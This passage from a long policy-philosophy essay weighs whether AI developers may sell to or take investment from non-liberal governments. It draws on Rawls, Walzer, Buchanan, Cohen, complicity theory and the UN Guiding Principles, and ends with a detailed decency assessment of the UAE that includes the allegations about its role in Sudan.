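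Relativists object to any standard of this kind. Audard attributes to John Gray and Barry Hindess an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Rawls derives his principles for relations between peoples by extending a liberal theory of justice.
2. Principles with that origin may be unacceptable to people in non-Western cultures.
3. Imposing unacceptable principles on other cultures is a form of imperialism.
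4. So Rawls's principles are a form of cultural imperialism.

Tan, although a critic of Rawls, gives the best reply. A principle can begin in one tradition and still be acceptable in others, and Rawls's test is whether decent peoples have their own reasons to accept it. Tan adds that no state now openly rejects human rights. Governments accused of torture usually deny it, which suggests that they recognize a norm against it. This argument works well for torture and slavery but less well for consultation. A ruler can sincerely believe that good government does not require consultation, and Rawls's evidence that non-liberal peoples would accept his principles is a hypothetical country.

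The complaint about second rank is harder to answer. In Rawls's thought experiment, liberal peoples choose the principles first, and decent peoples then decide whether to accept them. Rawls also hopes that decent societies will become liberal. Tan sees an advantage in this order because it shows that the liberals did not tailor their principles to please anyone. But in real negotiations, the party that writes the terms usually has more power than the party invited to sign them. A developer can reduce this problem by discussing its standard with non-liberal customers and giving reasons that do not presuppose liberalism, though it should not drop a ban on torture because a customer objects.

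Societies outside the decent category have a stronger complaint about their standing. Pogge's *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* notes that Rawls gives benevolent absolutisms, burdened societies and outlaw states no representatives, and so denies them equal respect. Maffettone thinks the real problem with Rawls's view of toleration is that it excludes too many societies, though most critics think it includes too many. But a benevolent absolutism has no institution through which its people can form a collective will, so it is unclear whether denying it equal standing insults them or only their ruler.

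### Other places to draw the line

The American political theorist Michael Walzer sets a lower threshold in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). Walzer argues that foreigners should presume a "fit" between a community and its government, because they usually know too little about its history and loyalties to judge otherwise, and because its people should decide for themselves whether to rebel. The presumption fails when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people. In one of Walzer's examples, Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into social democrats if added to their water supply. Walzer thinks using it would be wrong, even though nobody would get hurt, because Algerians' own religion and politics have value for them.

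One objection to Walzer's presumption is that people may fail to rebel because they fear the police. The presumption is also mainly a reason not to intervene, and it does not entitle a government to foreign technology. It may even count against some sales. If a community should settle its political struggles by itself, a foreign company that sells surveillance tools to the rulers is interfering on their side.

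Buchanan, in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), starts from justice for all persons and rejects the idea that peace among states is enough. On this view, a government is legitimate only if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone it rules, and respects those rights in doing so. Buchanan also sets a democratic minimum, which includes representative institutions that let people remove their highest officials. *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010) describes this minimum as a form of accountability that protects human rights, and considers it too weak. The argument for the minimum is largely practical, because rulers who can lose office have more reason to respect people's rights. A defender of benevolent absolutism could answer that some monarchs have protected rights well without elections, but their subjects have little protection if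 the next monarch is worse.

Joshua Cohen's *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006) comes closer to Rawls. Cohen, an American philosopher, believes that justice requires democracy but denies that democracy is a human right. Human rights, for Cohen, protect people's membership in a political society, and membership requires collective self-determination, which has three conditions:

- A political process represents the diverse interests and opinions of the people who are subject to the law.
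- Everyone has the right to dissent from collective decisions and appeal against them.
- The government normally explains its decisions in public and justifies them by an idea of the common good.

Democracy also requires equal political rights, which a society could lack while meeting all three conditions. The main question is whether officials will represent people who have less political power than others. Cohen's conditions have one clear advantage over Rawls's list of rights because they give everyone a right to dissent, which helps close the gap that Shang found.

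The strictest rule would let developers serve only democracies. Its supporters could argue that a government's authority to use powerful technology on people must come from those people, and that only elections with equal votes can provide it. On this view, anyone who supplies another kind of government strengthens power without authority. The argument is simple, and elections are easier to observe than good faith. But it is too broad, since it would also rule out selling a monarchy accounting software for its hospitals. It also offers no protection against an elected government that abuses a minority.

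Tan's view is stricter than this rule on rights but looser on trade. Tan would admit societies as equal members only if they honour the standard liberal rights, but recommends engagement with the rest. Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, goes further, arguing that Western foreign policy should take decency as its baseline instead of democracy. Williams thinks that gradual reform from within is more likely than outside pressure to produce lasting democracies. That is a reason not to force elections on a country, but it doesn't show whether selling AI to its rulers would help or hinder such reform.

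### Three invented states

Suppose three governments want to buy the same AI model. The first is a peaceful monarchy that secures everyone's basic rights but consults nobody. The second, much like Kazanistan, consults every group and lets all religions worship freely, but reserves its highest offices for followers of one. The third holds competitive elections with equal votes, but its police torture detainees from an ethnic minority as a matter of policy.

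| Threshold | Monarchy without consultation | Consultative religious state | Abusive electoral state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls: decency | No sanctions, but not an equal member | Equal member in good standing | Outlaw state |
| Walzer: presumed fit | Presumption holds | Presumption holds | Presumption holds unless the abuse reaches massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion |
| Buchanan: legitimacy through human rights | Protects basic rights, but fails the democratic minimum | Fails the democratic minimum | Fails to protect basic rights |
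| Cohen: self-determination | Fails | Passes if everyone can dissent and appeal | Fails because of the torture, despite equal votes |
| Tan: liberal rights | Not an equal member | Not an equal member | Not an equal member |
| Democracies only | Refuse to sell | Refuse to sell | Sell, if elections are enough to make a democracy |

Only the rule in the bottom row is directly about sales. The others concern war, sanctions, legitimacy or membership, so a developer that adopts one of them still has to decide how a government's failure to meet it affects a contract.

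Rawls and Tan disagree about whether the religious state is an equal member in good standing, but neither objects to ordinary trade, so their disagreement hardly affects whether a developer may license a model to check the state's food import permits. It would matter more if a liberal government offered to subsidize the licence in return for voting reforms, an offer Tan could support and Rawls would oppose. The dispute about the Western origin of the standard also changes little as long as the contract forbids only things like torture, which the customer already claims to reject. That dispute becomes important if the developer makes equal access to public office a condition of the sale.

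The disagreement between Rawls and Nussbaum can affect whether a developer should make a sale when the product itself would be used to treat people unequally. Suppose the religious state wants a model to screen candidates for judge and reject anyone of the wrong faith. Rawls's criteria allow the exclusion, so they give the developer no reason to refuse. Nussbaum's view gives the developer a reason to refuse, because the model would help deny particular people an equal chance at office.

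For the monarchy, the important disagreement is about how much consultation matters. A developer that follows Walzer would see no special problem with the monarchy's form of government. One that follows Rawls or Cohen could still sell the monarchy the permit checker. But it would have more reason to hesitate over a system that decides who gets housing or welfare payments, because people there have no established way to object to how the government uses the system.

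The most consequential disagreement is about whether elections are enough. A developer that serves any government with competitive elections could sell the abusive state a model to help its police choose whom to detain. Rawls, Buchanan, Cohen and Tan all give the developer grounds to refuse.

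## What a company owes, as distinct from a state

Rawls wrote *The Law of Peoples* to guide the foreign policy of liberal peoples. A company has no citizens or foreign policy, and it cannot admit a society as an equal member of anything. A developer could therefore accept every one of Rawls's arguments for tolerating decent societies and still ask why they should affect its choice of customers.

### Whether toleration binds a firm

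Rawls objects to governments subsidizing liberal reform abroad, but not to private persons funding it, because private money is not backed by a government's threats. By the same reasoning, a developer that gave money to a campaign for elections in Qatar would not breach a duty of toleration, though its Qatari customers might well resent the donation.

Rawls says in §6.2 that private persons still have a part in foreign policy. Officials should follow the principles that peoples share and use them to explain their policies to other peoples. Ordinary citizens should ask which foreign policy it would be most reasonable to advance if they were executives and legislators, and should repudiate officials and candidates who violate the shared principles.

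Rawls offers this ideal for judging governments, not for deciding what to buy or sell. An engineer who thinks like a legislator might conclude that the United States should keep friendly relations with Qatar, but still refuse to work on a Qatari contract herself. The ideal applies more directly when a company tries to shape policy. OpenAI plans its country partnerships in coordination with the US government, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, campaigns for strong export controls. People who do this work help make foreign policy, so it seems fair to expect the same kind of reasons from them as from an official. Under Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, those reasons must be ones that other peoples could reasonably accept. Fear that the buyer's army would attack its neighbours meets this test, but a wish to keep America ahead probably does not, at least when the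 other country is peaceful.

Companies can also cause some of the resentment that Rawls wanted toleration to prevent. If a leading developer announces that no country without elections deserves its product, people in a decent monarchy may feel insulted, much as they would if a foreign government had said it. The developer therefore has a reason to explain a refusal carefully. This reason is much weaker than a duty between equals, and it hardly applies to a small company whose opinion few people would notice.

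### When declining to sell amounts to a sanction

For Rawls, a sanction is a political measure that aims to make a people change its ways. Most refusals to sell have no such aim. A developer that declines because it has too few Arabic-speaking engineers is not sanctioning anyone. Neither is one that declines because it fears the police will use its model to find critics, since it wants to avoid taking part in a wrong and makes no demand about the constitution. A developer that will sell only once the country holds elections does have a sanction's purpose, but it has little power to achieve it alone because the government can buy from a competitor.

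The number of competitors therefore matters. If one company made the only software that could run a country's hospitals, its refusal could hurt patients as much as an embargo, whatever the company's motives. But a government refused by every developer of closed AI models could still download an open-weight model. The best of these was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed model on 3 December 2026, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A joint refusal by the closed developers would thus set a government back roughly three months in general capability, provided it had the chips and engineers to run the open-weight model.

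A refusal of service can have the purpose of an embargo even if its effect is weak. If the leading developers agreed to refuse all service to a decent monarchy until it introduced equal votes, Rawls's case against sanctions would apply to them almost fully. They would also be less accountable than a government, because voters can't remove chief executives as they can a foreign minister. An agreement among competitors to boycott a customer may also break antitrust law. If a government asked for the boycott, it would be that government's sanction, carried out by private companies.

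It would be different if the same developers agreed never to help any police force track peaceful critics. The monarchy could still keep its constitution and buy everything else they sell. A state isn't entitled to other people's help in frightening its residents, so it can't fairly complain when many companies agree to withhold that help.

### Permission to serve without a duty to serve

Toleration at most permits a developer to serve a decent government. It removes one objection, that the government is not liberal, and leaves the developer free to decline for other reasons. Rawls says that liberal societies are to cooperate with peoples in good standing, but a society can cooperate with another even if many of its companies never do business there.

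Developers turn down liberal governments too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms from the US Department of Defense because the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that the administration then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that Anthropic sued. The refusal did not deny that Americans are a people equal to others, and refusing Abu Dhabi the same uses would not seem to deny that Emiratis are. A developer would look disrespectful if it sold a surveillance tool to an elected government but refused it to a monarchy with the same safeguards.

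A developer could have a duty to serve a government, but probably only in rare cases. Suppose a government needs a model to trace a disease outbreak, and only one developer can supply it in time. That developer should help if it can do so without much burden to itself. It owes this to the people who might fall ill, so the duty doesn't depend on whether their government merits toleration. It would hold even under an outlaw state, although the developer might then choose to work through an aid agency.

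### Sharing responsibility for a customer's wrongs

When a government falls below the standard of decency, the main danger for a supplier is complicity. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat it as a matter of degree. An accomplice contributes to a wrong that someone else commits, and the accomplice's share of blame depends on four things:

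- **The wrong (W):** how bad the other party's act is.
- **Responsibility (R):** whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and knew or should have known that the act would contribute and that what it contributed to was wrong.
- **Contribution (C):** how central the accomplice's act is to the wrong, how close it comes to it, and whether anyone can reverse it.
- **Shared purpose (S):** how far the accomplice wants what the wrongdoer wants.

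In simplified notation, they combine these as

blame = (R × W × C) + (R × S).

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the way they combine is informative. Because the first three factors multiply, a supplier that contributes almost nothing bears little blame even for a terrible wrong, unless it shares the purpose. A supplier that wants the critics in prison is to blame for that even if its product turns out to be of little use to the police.

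If a developer licenses a model to the food import office of a state whose police torture prisoners, W is very high but C is close to zero. The licence may save the state money that it then spends on police, but the same is true of selling it paper or light bulbs. If the developer instead supplies the police with a model that sorts intercepted messages, C is high, and so is R, because anyone could foresee the use. The developer probably wants only the revenue and doesn't share the purpose of the police, which removes the second term but leaves the first.

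The words "should have known" matter for AI because a developer often cannot see what a ministry does with a model's answers. Ignorance is a good excuse if the developer asked sensible questions and the ministry lied, but a poor one if the developer avoided asking.

Lepora and Goodin also argue that an act can be complicit and still be right on balance. Their main case is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, where leaders of the killing were in control and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid organisations stayed because refugees depended on them. A developer could make a similar argument for supplying hospitals under a brutal government, though it would be less convincing from a company that profits from the contract. The developer would also need to show that patients benefit and could not get the same help in a less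 compromising way.

#### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not binding law, but they give companies a more practical way to sort their responsibilities. IHRB urged Anthropic to adopt a human rights policy along these lines, arguing that a company's ethics should not depend on the personal convictions of its chief executive. What a company must do depends on how it is involved in the harm:

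| Involvement | Example with an AI model | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The developer carelessly exposes users' private conversations | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| It contributes to harm by others | The developer builds a tool that helps police find and detain peaceful critics | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help with the remedy |
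| Its product is directly linked to harm by a customer, without any contribution from the company | A ministry breaks its contract and uses an office assistant to draft charges against a critic | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

A company with too little influence should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would itself harm people. John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the principles, thought that whether a company is contributing to a harm or only directly linked to it depends partly on the quality of the company's own precautions. If the developer of the office assistant learns about the charges and does nothing for a year, it becomes hard to argue that the developer isn't contributing.

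The Guiding Principles use a much longer list of rights than Rawls does. At a minimum, a company must respect the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which comprises the Universal Declaration and two later covenants and includes free expression and genuine elections with equal suffrage. A company can still serve a decent non-liberal government that denies some of these rights, because the principles concern harms connected with the company's own work. A model that checks food permits for a decent monarchy plays no part in denying its people equal votes. But a model that screens candidates for judge by religion would help deny equal access to public office, so the developer should refuse to supply it even though Rawls's criteria allow the exclusion. A developer can use Rawls's short list to decide which governments it may deal with, and the longer list to decide what it may do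 for them.

### Rulers without their people's authority

Leif Wenar, a political philosopher, raises an objection that applies even when the product is harmless. Wenar's *Blood Oil* (2016) is about natural resources, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country's natural resources belong to its people, as both human rights covenants imply in their first article.
2. A ruler may therefore sell them only with the people's authorization.
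3. People cannot authorize a sale if they cannot find out about it, discuss it and object to it without serious fear.
4. Where they cannot do these things, the ruler is selling what belongs to someone else, and foreign customers are buying stolen goods.

Under importing countries' laws, a sale of oil is generally valid if the seller controls the oil, even by force. Wenar mainly wants governments to change those laws, so his proposal is not primarily addressed to individual companies.

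An AI developer usually sells to the ruler rather than buying from him, but the ruler may pay with oil money. If that taints the payment, it also taints payment for vaccines, which seems too strong. What the money buys matters. A guardian who spends a child's inheritance without permission does less wrong by buying the child medicine than by buying a lock for the outside of the child's door. A company that sells surveillance tools to such a ruler may be helping him use the people's own money to control them.

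Wenar's conditions require less than democracy. A real consultation hierarchy might meet them, because its members can learn what the government is doing and dissent from it. A benevolent absolutism probably would not, so Wenar's view gives developers a reason to be cautious about doing business with one.

### The substitution argument

A common answer to all of these worries is that refusing to sell changes nothing, because another supplier will step in. The claim is partly a matter of fact, and it can be written as

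added harm = harm with the sale − harm with the best substitute,

where the best substitute is whatever the customer would really use if the developer refused.

Suppose an interior ministry wants a model to sort intercepted messages. All of these numbers are illustrative:

| What the ministry uses | Wrongful detentions in a year |
|---|---|
| The developer's model | 400 |
| A rival's closed model | 395 |
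| The best open-weight model | 360 |
| No AI model | 100 |

If the rival is ready to sell, the developer's sale adds 400 − 395 = 5 wrongful detentions. If the rival won't sell, the ministry's alternative is the open-weight model, so the developer's sale adds 400 − 360 = 40. When both companies are willing to sell, the developer's refusal alone would therefore prevent only 5 detentions and the rival's alone would prevent none, but a joint refusal would prevent 40.

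The ministry may also fail to get the open-weight model working. Suppose both companies refuse and there is a 30% chance that it ends up with no model. The expected number of detentions without a sale is then 0.7 × 360 + 0.3 × 100 = 282, and the harm added by a sale rises to 118 detentions. So a developer that assumes a perfect substitute could badly underestimate the effect of its own sale.

A sale can also reduce the number of detentions. If the developer sold a restricted version and its monitoring kept detentions to 250, there would be 110 fewer than if the ministry used the open-weight model. But a ministry that wants to detain critics has little reason to accept the restrictions. A reduction is more likely where the customer's main purpose is legitimate and abuse is a side risk.

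#### How good the substitute is

There is fairly good evidence about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that rates models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index.

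The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

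These figures strengthen the substitution argument, but how much a delay matters depends on the task. A developer that withholds its best hacking model from an aggressive government may give potential victims half a year to repair their systems. Checking permits or sorting messages probably doesn't need the latest model, so a three-month delay makes little difference. The UAE is also well placed to use a substitute, because G42's subsidiary Core42 already runs open-weight models.

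The substitute may be more dangerous in some respects. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Nobody can enforce safeguards on a model once its weights are public. This is a reason to supply a closed model to a customer who would otherwise use an open one, but only if the closed model has working controls.

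#### Whether making no difference is an excuse

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover contrasts this with a line from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover is wary of making that an absolute rule, since it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of what happens to the victims. But he thinks people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, including the influence a refusal may have on others and the way accepting once makes the next acceptance easier.

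Glover also describes a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit steals one bowl. Later, each takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover counts each bandit's tiny share as a real fraction of the harm. Similar reasoning applies when many developers each supply a small part of a surveillance system.

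Lepora and Goodin reply more directly that a contribution can count towards complicity if it is necessary along *some* route by which the wrong could happen, even if there are other routes. Otherwise two willing suppliers could each point to the other, and neither would share any responsibility for what the customer did. This seems right, because a supplier can take part in wronging the victims even if its refusal would not have helped them. Whether refusal would help may well decide the matter for a permit system with some risk of abuse. But a developer should refuse to supply a tool whose main purpose is to find critics for the police to torture, even if it expects a competitor to accept.

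Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company's refusal can lead to stricter terms even after another supplier has stepped in. IHRB reports that OpenAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models within 24 hours of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which had refused that wording for months. OpenAI then faced a backlash from the public and its own staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it "shouldn't have rushed", and OpenAI revised the terms to rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for some high-stakes automated decisions. The backlash might have come without Anthropic's refusal, and it is unclear whether the new clauses will hold in practice. A contract with an Emirati ministry might also attract less attention than one with the Pentagon.

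### Taking a government's money

Money can also flow from a government to a developer as investment, which need not involve any service at all. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich "dictators", and called that a real downside, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* sets out the reasoning:

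- The Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.
- Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the region because authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A narrow, purely financial investment would not give them that control.
- Competitors were already making deeper deals in the Gulf, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage.
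- Serving customers in the region was a separate matter and purely positive, as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

Amodei also saw a risk that investors who might put money into later rounds would have some "soft power", which could make it harder for Anthropic to resist their other requests. The plan was to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse if anyone made them.

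Abu Dhabi's MGX, which had already invested in OpenAI, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion round in May. It bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November and had a paper gain of about $20 billion on 19 November, as Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund also joined the May round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

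Critics accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy over these investments. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* contrasts them with a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and warned about authoritarian governments in general. MGX's chair is Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser, whom researchers and journalists have linked to the surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment makes Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments look cynical. Anthropic declined to comment. The Intercept acknowledges that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

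Amodei answered the charge in the memo by arguing that a company can consistently want a rule against something for everyone and then reluctantly do it once the rule has failed. That is sound if the harm comes mainly from many companies doing it. A factory owner can campaign for a pollution tax without closing the factory first. But the argument would not excuse something wrong in itself, and it is a form of the substitution argument, so Glover's point about side effects applies. Amodei complained in the same memo about a "race to the bottom" in dealings with the Gulf, and every company that joins makes it easier for the next to follow.

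#### Whether investment is better or worse than service

Judged by complicity alone, accepting investment from a repressive government is usually less serious than supplying its security services. Selling a government a model gives it a capability it can use, possibly on its own residents, while selling it shares gives it a financial return and perhaps some influence over the company. The government could spend that return on police, but the company would then be contributing only remotely to what the police do. Accepting investment may be more serious than supplying the government's hospitals, which at least benefits residents directly.

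Wenar's objection applies to both, since either way the company takes money that the ruler may have had no right to spend. With an investment, the people's wealth has at least become an asset. If Abu Dhabi's oil belongs to its people, they also have a claim to MGX's $20 billion gain, though they have no elected government to press it for them.

The particular danger of investment is that it can distort the developer's judgement. Suppose Anthropic discovers that an Emirati agency is misusing Claude. Deciding whether to cut it off is harder if another arm of the same state might help finance the company's next project. Going public may reduce this pressure, because anyone can now buy the shares and Anthropic has other ways to raise money, but MGX has built its position over several rounds. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so a joint refusal by the three developers would require each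 to turn away a state that part-owns it.

The investor may also be a customer. The Intercept found internet records indicating that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show what anyone used the tools for, though it was probably ordinary office work. Still, the records make it harder to treat investment and service as separate relationships. A developer that wants to be able to judge the UAE as a customer has a good reason to refuse its investment, even if the developer keeps serving Emirati hospitals.

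#### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic has been much stricter with customers under Chinese control. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. It also covers owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea, and was the first of its kind from a major American AI company, according to The Decoder.

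Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons for the rule. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Customers could also use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic is trying to deny a rival state certain capabilities, not to change how China governs itself, so the rule is not a sanction in Rawls's sense. But it is broad enough that a Chinese-owned dental software company in Singapore loses access however it uses the model.

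The worry about compulsion also applies to the UAE. G42 answers to the national security adviser, so the state would hardly need a law to get its cooperation. Yet Anthropic serves the region, and the ownership rule does not appear to affect G42. This difference in treatment could be justified on security grounds, since China is a military rival of the United States with leading AI companies of its own, and the UAE is an American partner. But those grounds concern a state's power and its relations with Washington, so they would apply equally to a rival that treated its people decently. Nor does being an American partner ensure that a government will treat its people well.

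## Judging a government against the test

Most of Rawls's questions are about things that somebody already investigates, such as torture, forced labour and the treatment of religious minorities. But no organisation publishes a decency rating, so a developer has to assemble one from sources that are mainly about democracy or the rule of law.

### Finding evidence for each question

The most useful source is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project in Sweden in which experts score each country on hundreds of specific points. Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data* explains that V-Dem divides civil liberties into three kinds: physical integrity (freedom from torture and political killings by the government), private liberties (such as property, movement, religion and freedom from forced labour) and political liberties. Rawls's list of human rights covers most of physical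 integrity and private liberties but little of political liberties. A developer can therefore get a rough first answer from the scores for physical integrity and private liberties, leaving out those for political liberties.

V-Dem also scores how governments make decisions, including whether leaders give reasons, respect counterarguments and consult widely. These scores come closer to measuring what Rawls means by consultation than any election data does.

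The table matches the fifteen questions of Rawls's test to evidence, listing the questions by number. The figures in brackets are the UAE's 2026 scores out of four.

| Question | V-Dem indicator | Freedom House sub-score | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and respect abroad (1–2) | None | None | UN panels and fact-finding missions |
| Subsistence (3) | None | None | UN data on hunger and poverty |
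| Killing, torture and arrest (4) | Political killings; torture | Physical force and war (1); due process (1) | US State Department reports; UN experts |
| Slavery and forced labour (5) | Forced labour | Economic exploitation (1) | Complaints to the International Labour Organization |
| Religion (6) | Religious freedom; repression of religious organisations | Religious practice (2) | World Justice Project |
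| Emigration and property (7–8) | Foreign movement; property rights | Movement (1); property (1) | Travel bans |
| Courts and law (9–10) | Access to justice | Equal treatment (1); due process (1) | World Justice Project |
| Officials' good faith (11) | Reasoned and common-good justifications | Openness of government (0) | Published judgments |
| Consultation (12–13) | Range of consultation; consultation of civil society | Political rights of social groups (1) | Rules on who may vote, sit and speak |
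| Dissent and replies (14–15) | Respect for counterarguments | Freedom to express views (1) | Arrests of critics |

The World Justice Project, an American organisation, surveys households as well as legal experts about the rule of law, so it is a useful check on V-Dem, which relies mostly on experts.

Good faith, meaning that judges believe in the law they apply, is the hardest part of the test to measure. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, considered several possible signs of it. Judicial independence was not a useful sign, because judges whom a ruler appoints will probably support the system whatever it does. In Qatar, about half the judges were foreigners who needed the state's permission to stay in the country. Corruption was not a useful sign either, since low pay or family obligations can cause it. Förster settled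 for treating respect for human rights as the sign of good faith. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it means using the same evidence to judge both respect for human rights and good faith.

### Why a single score cannot measure decency

Ethiopia and the UAE both scored 18 out of 100 in Freedom House's 2026 ratings, according to *Finland Flourishes As Freedom Flounders In The ‘Land Of The Free’* (2026), but they would fare very differently on Rawls's questions. Ethiopia's government fought a civil war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 and then fought militias in Amhara, and millions of Ethiopians have needed food aid. The UAE has had no civil war, and hunger there is rare. But Ethiopians vote for a national parliament in multi-party elections, however unfair, while Emiratis elect only half of an advisory body.

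In a total score, a gain in one area can also offset a loss in another. Suppose the UAE legalised political parties, raising its mark for them from zero to two, but began persecuting religious minorities, lowering its mark for religion from two to zero. It would still score 18, but in Rawls's terms it would have lost one of its few clear passes and gained nothing he requires.

Leaving out the irrelevant items doesn't solve the problem. Seven Freedom House sub-scores correspond fairly closely to Rawls's rights. They cover religion, due process, physical force, equal treatment, movement, property and economic exploitation. The UAE scores 8 out of 28 on them, or 29%. But a decent society has to secure every one of these rights, so a government's lowest score matters more than its average.

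V-Dem's main index has the same weakness. V-Dem combines torture, political killings, forced labour and access to justice, among other things, into an index of individual liberty, which feeds into a larger index of liberal democracy. For each component, V-Dem publishes a "uniqueness" figure, the share of that component's variation that the individual liberty index does not capture. Uniqueness is 0.385 for torture and 0.515 for forced labour. The individual liberty index therefore loses about half of the differences between countries in forced labour, before V-Dem adds elections.

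Neither index covers conduct abroad. The UAE also scored 18 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2024* (2024). Serious evidence about the UAE's part in a foreign war emerged between that edition and the 2026 one, but its score could not reflect this because Freedom House rates freedom inside a country.

### The United Arab Emirates

| Questions | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peace and respect abroad (1–2) | Fail | Strong evidence of military support for a militia in Sudan |
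| Subsistence (3) | Pass | Very rich state, though employers sometimes leave migrants unpaid |
| Killing, torture and arrest (4) | Fail | Disappearances and arbitrary detention |
| Slavery and forced labour (5) | Doubtful | Good laws, but many migrants depend on one employer |
| Religion (6) | Pass | Minorities can worship, within limits |
| Emigration and property (7–8) | Doubtful | Most people can leave and own things, but low marks for both |
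| Courts and law (9–11) | Fail in political cases | No independent judiciary |
| Consultation (12–13) | Fail | Most residents have no representatives |
| Dissent and replies (14–15) | Fail | Long prison sentences for critics |

#### The war in Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In October 2025 the RSF captured the city of El Fasher after an 18-month siege. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission judged the mass killings that followed to be signs of a "genocidal path". For Rawls's test, the issue is whether the UAE helped the RSF, which carried out the killings.

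Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in May that Global Security Services Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, had hired hundreds of Colombian contractors who later fought beside the RSF. On their way to Sudan, they passed through an Emirati military base and what appeared to be a second one. One contractor said that nobody stamped their passports and that Emiratis trained him. The organization also had company records and videos whose locations it had checked. A senior official of the UAE's presidential court founded the company, though he transferred his shares in 2017.

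The UN mission reached similar conclusions in September. Its chair told the Human Rights Council that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network of people and companies in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF with weapons, drones and personnel (UN Geneva, *HRC63*, 2026). The UN put the number of Colombian contractors at up to 2,000. According to Africanews (2026), the mission also found that foreign drones had strengthened the RSF's opponent, the Sudanese army.

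The most direct allegation, made in December in Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026), was that Emirati authorities had trained the Colombians and given them instructions. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reports that the organisation interviewed seven Colombian fighters and 11 former RSF officers. The interviewees described training for RSF fighters at the Ghiyathi base in Abu Dhabi, and messages in which apparent Emirati officers gave RSF commanders operational instructions.

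The UAE denies all of this. Its mission in Geneva said in September that the country was not involved in the war and had given no arms to any party since it began (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*). The mission condemned abuses by both sides, said the UAE was committed to the UN sanctions, called for the arms embargo to cover all of Sudan, and asked investigators to corroborate their information independently. A confidential UN report in November, which also described the company's recruitment of Colombians, drew another long denial, according to the headline of PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026).

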